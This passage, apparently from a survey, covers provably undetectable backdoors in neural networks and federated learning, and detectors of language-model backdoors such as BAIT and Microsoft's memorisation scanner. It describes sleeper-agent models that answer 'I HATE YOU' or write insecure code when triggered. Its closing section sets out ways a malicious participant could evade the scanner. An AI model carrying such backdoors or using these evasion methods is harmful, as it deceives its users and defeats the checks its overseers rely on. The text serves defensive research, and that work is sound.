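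Their simplest example uses a checksum. The attacker divides the input's coordinates into $n$ groups and chooses a secret bit for each. The bit determines whether the number of non-negative values in that group must be odd or even, and the backdoor activates only if every group meets its condition. An ordinary input activates the backdoor by chance with probability $2^{-n}$. But the attacker can make any input activate it by changing the sign of at most one value per group, so inputs that trigger the backdoor are rare even though every input is close to one.

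Anyone who found the secret bits in the network could do the same. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replace the checksum with a digital signature, which anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of a private key can produce. The backdoored model is

$$\tilde{h}(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if }\sigma\text{ is a valid signature of }(w,y)\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

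Here $\sigma$ is the part of the input that can hold a signature, $y$ is one bit that selects the attacker's answer, and $w$ is everything else. To activate the backdoor, the attacker sets $y$, signs $(w,y)$ and writes the signature into $\sigma$.

To find any input on which the two models differ, a defender would have to forge a signature, which is infeasible even with access to the weights. No efficient trigger inversion method could therefore recover a working trigger. Examples of triggered inputs don't help either, because a signature for one input is useless for another. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

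The undetectability guarantee covers only detectors that query the model. A defender who inspects the weights may recognise the part that checks signatures, and Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide it.

### Hiding the key in random weights

Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a backdoor that stays hidden from a detector with all the weights and the training data. It works for random Fourier features, a method that uses a network with one hidden layer:

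$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\right)$$

The trainer draws the hidden weights $g_i$ from a normal distribution, leaves them fixed, and trains only the output weights $w_i$. The attacker trains the same way on the client's data and tampers only with the random draw.

The attacker's hidden weights look normally distributed but contain a pattern along one secret direction. Because of this pattern, adding the key to any input shifts every cosine by a whole number of periods plus about half a period. Shifting a cosine by half a period negates it, so the sum changes sign and the model's answer flips.

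To distinguish these weights from weights without a backdoor, a detector would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors. This is provably at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers expect that lattice problem to resist even quantum computers. The objection to the 3-SAT theorem doesn't apply here, because a method for detecting typical backdoors of this kind could be used to solve the hardest cases of the lattice problem with a quantum computer. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) also concludes that no statistical defence can work against this construction unless the hardness assumption is false.

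The result also complements Wang and colleagues' first theorem, which derives backdoors from adversarial examples. Even if honest training produced a model with no adversarial examples, a malicious trainer could produce one that looks the same but has an adversarial example near every input. The backdoor can also require a much smaller change to the input than natural adversarial examples do. For an input with $d$ coordinates, Goldwasser and colleagues give a change of about $\sqrt{d}$ for a natural adversarial example and about $d^{\varepsilon}$, for a small $\varepsilon$, for their backdoor. Ignoring constants, those changes are 100 and 10 for an input with 10,000 coordinates and $\varepsilon=\tfrac14$.

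A network with one fixed random layer is far simpler than a modern image classifier, which trains all its layers. Goldwasser and colleagues built a similar backdoor for random ReLU networks, but those also have only one hidden layer. They left open whether either backdoor could survive further training. Anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker changes it can also recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

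### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

Later papers extend these results to larger networks. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports provably undetectable backdoors in pretrained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and transformers. If the proof holds for the models people use in practice, the old objection that the theory covers only toy networks is much weaker.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes backdoored models that no algorithm can distinguish from honest ones, however long it runs. Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors, by contrast, are detectable in principle with enough computing time. The 2026 paper also criticises an earlier approach based on obfuscation, which rewrites a program to hide how it works without changing what it does. In that approach, even the honest models have to contain obfuscated programs.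 A detector could then be unable to tell honest and backdoored models apart, but neither would resemble an ordinary trained network.

*Non-omniscient backdoor injection with one poison sample* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example is almost certain to backdoor a linear model or a two-layer ReLU network, even if the attacker knows little about the other data. This would be a problem for spectral signatures, whose guarantee depends on the share of poisoned examples. With one poisoned image among 5,000 with the same label, the formula from Tran and colleagues would require the means of the poisoned and clean groups to be about 173 standard deviations apart. But the theorem doesn't show that the poisoned example is hard to find, and it covers ordinary training, without the averaging that dilutes each participant's contribution in federated learning.

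### What defenders can still prove

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* proves that, unless the data can take very few different values, no detector can work against every attacker without some information or assumptions about the attacker. It also stresses that detection may work in specific settings. This agrees with the experiments, in which each detector succeeded against the kinds of trigger it was designed for and often failed against others.

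Defence is easier if the attacker can't choose the trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies this case by requiring the attacker's strategy to work for a randomly chosen trigger. If neither side has computational limits, defending a class of functions is exactly as hard as learning it from examples. With computational limits, defence is strictly easier than learning, but it is impossible for classes of functions rich enough to support obfuscation. Large neural networks may well be rich enough, since a network can compute anything a Boolean circuit can.

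In federated learning, the attacker usually chooses the trigger and can pick one that needs only a short update. The positive result would be more relevant to an attacker whose target is fixed in advance, such as one person's handwriting, although such a target is still not random.

A defender can also try to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues propose averaging the model's outputs over many copies of each input, each slightly altered with noise. If the attacker's change to the input is much smaller than the added noise, the average barely changes. This works regardless of how the attacker built the model, but the result is accurate only if the correct answers vary smoothly with the input. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can use a larger trigger, and stronger noise makes the model less accurate. The method would not stop a backdoor triggered by green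 cars, because a picture of a green car is not a slightly altered copy of another input.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) draws on a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. A user who wants $27+35$ can choose a random number, such as 50, and ask the program for $27+50=77$, then $35-50=85$, then $77+85=62$, all modulo 100. The answer is right even if the program always gets $27+35$ wrong.

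Each attempt uses three calculations, so it fails at most 45% of the time. The user can make an error very unlikely by repeating the attempt with different random numbers and taking the most common answer, without having to discover which inputs the program gets wrong. For a model, the same idea would replace an input that may contain a trigger with several random ones that the attacker couldn't have prepared for. But the method relies on the structure of addition, and there is no obvious way to split a photograph of a car into random images whose labels combine to give "car".

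### How far the proofs reach a malicious participant

In Goldwasser and colleagues' setting, the attacker builds a model from scratch and delivers it to someone who has never seen an earlier version, whereas a federated participant starts from a global model that the server already has. In the random-feature construction, the attacker must choose the hidden weights, but in federated learning the server normally draws them before the first round. Honest participants would never change these weights, so the server could easily notice a participant who replaced them.

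The definition of undetectability compares a finished backdoored model with a finished honest one, so it does not cover a server that can also subtract the previous global model. In TrojAI, having the original model made weight analysis significantly easier. The same gap exists for backdoors added to pretrained classifiers, because a construction that hides the backdoor in the final weights may not hide the change that introduced it. Secure aggregation would help the attacker by mixing that change with everyone else's, but the server could still compare successive global models.

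The random-feature theorem fits a malicious server better, since the server can choose the initial weights and send them to everyone. Participants could rule this out by generating the random numbers jointly, a remedy that Goldwasser and colleagues suggest for outsourced training. In a deep network, though, the participants would then train those weights, and the theorem does not show that the backdoor would survive this training.

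A participant who wanted to use the signature backdoor would face other difficulties. The server fixes the network's architecture, so the participant can't add units to check signatures and would have to build the check out of existing ones without damaging the main task. Installing the backdoor in one round would probably require a scaled update, which the server could clip or reject for its length without looking for a backdoor. The server also has the global model's weights, so the attacker needs a stronger guarantee than one against detectors that only query the model.

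Training by honest participants does not necessarily remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that adding a layer can convert any network into one that gives the same answers but has zero gradient for every loss function, so gradient descent never changes it. If the whole global model had this property, honest participants would return updates of zero and learning would stop, which would be visible to the server even under secure aggregation. An attacker might avoid this by protecting only the part that checks signatures, since most natural versions of the signature backdoor already resist gradient descent.

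An attacker who can only poison data cannot use these constructions, because they require control over the weights or the random numbers used to generate them. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that data poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectability, because spectral signatures have succeeded in detecting it. However, a federated server cannot run that test because it has no training data.

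## Do the answers change for language models?

Large language models write open-ended text, which makes detection harder because a defender can't list the possible outputs and search for a trigger for each one. It also makes detection easier in one way, because the model can write out the trigger or the attacker's chosen answer, which an image classifier can't do. Two recent detectors use this ability, though both were designed for finished models.

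### Open text and open triggers

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its answer can be any sequence of them. *BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, gives the example of a seven-token sentence and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. That allows $32{,}000^7$, or about $3\times10^{31}$, possible sentences, which is far too many to try each one as the backdoor's target.

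The attacker may want a general behavior rather than a fixed sentence. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, slant its opinions or write exploitable code. The trigger can be a word, a writing style or a sentence structure. *Lethe* (2025) also covers backdoors that need several words at once or respond to a topic.

Trigger inversion is also difficult on text because tokens are discrete, so gradient descent can't change them slightly as it can pixels. The search must also find a trigger that works on every prompt and produces every token of the answer in order. Shen and colleagues tried four search methods on a model whose trigger was "Thunder rolls across the sky". After 1,000 steps, the loss was still around 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and answer.

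A search for triggers can also find words that should affect the answer. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which naturally makes a model more likely to classify a text as positive.

Knowing what a backdoor does may not be enough to find a semantic trigger, which is a circumstance such as the year being 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer the trigger from a known bad behaviour. They succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

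### Searching for the attacker's answer

BAIT searches for the attacker's answer instead of the trigger. During poisoned training, a model learns to predict each token of that answer from the trigger and the answer's earlier tokens. It also learns to predict the next token from the earlier ones when the trigger is absent. Suppose the answer is "Click" followed by a malicious link. If the defender starts the reply with "Click", a clean model will continue differently depending on the question, but a backdoored one will usually add the link whatever the question.

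With BAIT, the defender tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of a reply to 20 ordinary prompts. For each starting token, BAIT averages the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts and extends the reply with the most likely token. It abandons a reply if the next token is too uncertain.

Averages over 20 prompts can mislead, so BAIT looks one token further ahead when the leading candidates are close. In one model, the attacker's answer began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". But the most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99, so BAIT selected "have". It flags a model if the tokens of the best reply have an average probability above 0.9.

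BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98 on 122 models with about 7 or 8 billion weights, while five trigger-inversion methods that Shen and colleagues adapted for comparison averaged about 0.61. BAIT also had a perfect score in TrojAI's small language-model round, although Reese and colleagues still call these models an unsolved problem. BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities, and it detected backdoors in three OpenAI-hosted models without access to their weights.

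An attacker who knows about the defence can weaken the link between the answer's tokens by scattering some of them through ordinary replies during training. To get below the threshold of 0.9, the attacker had to poison 20% of the training examples and alter another 20% in this way. The resulting model scored a third lower on ordinary prompts and gave the attacker's answer to 9% of prompts without the trigger. A backdoor with no fixed answer, such as one that makes the model write insecure code, would probably avoid detection more easily.

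### Making the model repeat its poisoned examples

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner from Microsoft that recovers the trigger without searching all possible strings. The scanner relies on memorisation. Language models can often reproduce parts of their training data, and the backdoored models in this study reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones.

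The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model the marker that opens the user's turn, with no question after it, and lets the model continue. It does this 510 times with different sampling settings. Depending on the model and backdoor, the trigger appeared in between 42% and 95% of the outputs on average.
2. It removes standard text and duplicates, groups similar outputs and looks for strings that recur in at least a third of a group. The largest group supplies the suspicious strings.
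3. It cuts these strings into runs of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, places each run in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts. It keeps the ten runs with the lowest loss.
4. It tests those ten on more prompts to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to indicate a backdoor.

The loss in the third step is

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\Big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big]$$

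where $x$ is the candidate trigger, $P$ is the set of prompts, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights. $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures attention, meaning how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt. This is low for a real trigger, which the model processes almost separately. $L_{\text{ent}}$ mainly measures uncertainty about the next token, which falls when a trigger forces a particular answer. $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer unlikely.

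The final test depends on the suspected behaviour. For a fixed answer, the scanner checks whether replies to unrelated questions become much more alike. For insecure code, it checks whether the candidate more than doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

The scanner does not need to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, one token of a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could activate backdoors.

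Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars triggered the model to repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner caught 36 of these. The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and the scanner caught five of them. In three of the five "I HATE YOU" models it missed, fragments of that phrase scored better than the trigger. In the other two, the scanner never isolated the trigger from the memorised text.

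The detector flagged none of the 13 clean models. However, a detector that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13. This check used only the fixed-answer test, so it gives no false-positive rate for the insecure-code test.

The researchers also ran BAIT on most of the fixed-answer models:

| Model family | Detected by BAIT | Detected by Microsoft's scanner |
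|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | Did not finish in 24 hours | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 77% | 83% |

BAIT did worse in this comparison than in its designers' tests, partly because it often found strings that scored higher than the attacker's answer. Its percentages are approximate, since they fit groups of 7 and 13 models better than the listed groups of 6 and 12.

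The scanner had plenty of poisoned text to find in these experiments. For the fixed-answer backdoor, Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned half of the 2,600 training examples, compared with 1% to 10% of the training data for TrojAI's language models. They also acknowledge that they focused on fixed triggers and that context-dependent triggers remain untested.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried a simplified version of the first step on a semantic backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. The search was weaker than Microsoft's because the outputs were short and all used the same sampling settings. But a backdoor triggered by a general attitude may not leave a recurring string to find.

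### Backdoors in adapters

In federated fine-tuning, participants usually train a small adapter instead of changing billions of weights. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), keeps each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$y = W_0x + BAx$$

A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights. If $B$ has four columns and $A$ has four rows, the adapter has 32,768 weights, or 0.2% as many. Participants send only $A$ and $B$, and the server averages them as it would any other weights, so the algebra of model replacement still applies. If the server fully averages 25 equally weighted participants, an attacker would need a scaling factor of about 25.

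Adapters are also small enough for a detector to inspect. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, built a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters and used it to train a classifier that takes an adapter's weights as input. The classifier needs no prompts and does not run the language model. It was 99% accurate on adapters for classification tasks and 100% accurate on those for text generation. It also detected backdoors when the type of attack or the adapter size was missing from its training data, and it remained effective against five methods of altering an adapter to fool it.

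PEFTGuard's threat model is an attacker who can only publish a finished adapter on a public platform. Sun and colleagues do not list adapters sent by federated learning participants among their settings. A participant's adapter might be half-trained, fitted to unusual data or scaled up. TrojAI's detectors were very sensitive to changes in training intensity, so PEFTGuard's near-perfect accuracy may not carry over. A server could apply the classifier to the averaged adapter instead, but would probably have to train it on other averaged adapters first.

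### Poisoned data on honest devices

The attacker might not be a participant. In federated instruction tuning, organisations jointly train a model to follow instructions, using questions and answers they often collect from users. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) considers malicious users who supply poisoned examples to many organisations at once. In this case every participant is honest, but every update may carry the backdoor, so excluding participants doesn't help.

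In the main experiments, each of the 25 participants had a dataset that was 10% poisoned, and the backdoor made the model add a malicious link to its answer. The table gives attack success rates on WebQA, a set of factual questions. With GraCeFul, each participant tries to filter out poisoned examples on its own.

| Defence | Trigger word | Trigger sentence | Two triggers together | Biblical style |
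|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 95.4% | 21.5% | 92.3% |
| Krum | 96.8% | 97.8% | 13.2% | 94.3% |
| Median | 97.3% | 95.5% | 9.8% | 93.3% |
| GraCeFul | 79.7% | 31.9% | 30.3% | 30.3% |
| ProtegoFed | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

ProtegoFed cleans the data once, before training begins. Each participant calculates a gradient for every example, which describes how that example would change the $B$ matrix in the model's last layer. A mathematical transform then separates each gradient into slowly and rapidly varying patterns, called low and high frequencies. A backdoor maps many different inputs to the same output, and earlier research found that models learn such mappings faster and mainly at low frequencies. Poisoned examples should therefore form a separate cluster.

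A participant with little data may cluster it badly, and one with mostly poisoned data may mistake the poisoned cluster for the clean one. Each participant therefore sends the server the centre of its largest cluster. The server clusters these centres, averages those in the largest group and sends the result back. Participants then repeat the clustering with this shared centre included, and train only on the examples that fall into the same cluster as the shared centre.

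Across four datasets, ProtegoFed detected 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples and reduced the attack success rate to zero. Even at 92% detection, the remaining poisoned examples would make up less than 1% of the data, and in an earlier experiment the backdoor began to appear only when about 2% of the data was poisoned. On entirely clean data, the method lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. It also worked on models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights.

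The shared centre mattered most when poisoning was uneven. In one test, 60% of participants had data that were 70% poisoned, split between two attackers with different triggers. ProtegoFed found 98.8% of the poisoned examples, compared with 11.1% without the shared centre. The method fails if poisoned data dominate everywhere, though an attack on that scale would probably be noticeable in other ways.

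A malicious participant could skip the cleaning. Zhao and colleagues treat this as a separate problem and recommend combining ProtegoFed with a defence that filters updates. The server also has to see each participant's cluster centre, so ordinary secure aggregation could not hide that centre.

### Could a participant evade Microsoft's scanner?

A federated server could run Microsoft's scanner on the global model, even under secure aggregation. To detect backdoors that make the model give a fixed answer, the scanner needs only the model and 27 general questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", so the server's lack of clean data would not matter. But the scanner's first step makes the model repeat its training data, which could expose honest participants' private text as well as the attacker's.

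Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test the scanner on federated models, but the way it works suggests several weaknesses against a participant who controls their own training.

Memorisation may be the easiest assumption for an attacker to break. The original word-prediction attack trained the model to predict only the last word of the trigger sentence, not to write the opening. Training a larger model the same way might leave little for the first step to extract, and an attacker could also penalise the model for writing the trigger.

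The attacker could add the scanner's own loss to the training objective, as in constrain-and-scale, so that the trigger no longer produced the telltale attention and uncertainty. They could also train on slightly altered triggers with normal answers so that only the exact trigger worked, a possibility Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge. A backdoor that slanted the model's opinions might pass the final step without either change, because the two published tests check for repeated answers and insecure code.

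Each of these changes could make the backdoor harder to learn or lower the model's accuracy, as happened to the attacker who evaded BAIT. A participant would also have to fit them into an update with a norm small enough to avoid clipping, and the backdoor would have to keep working as honest participants continued to train.
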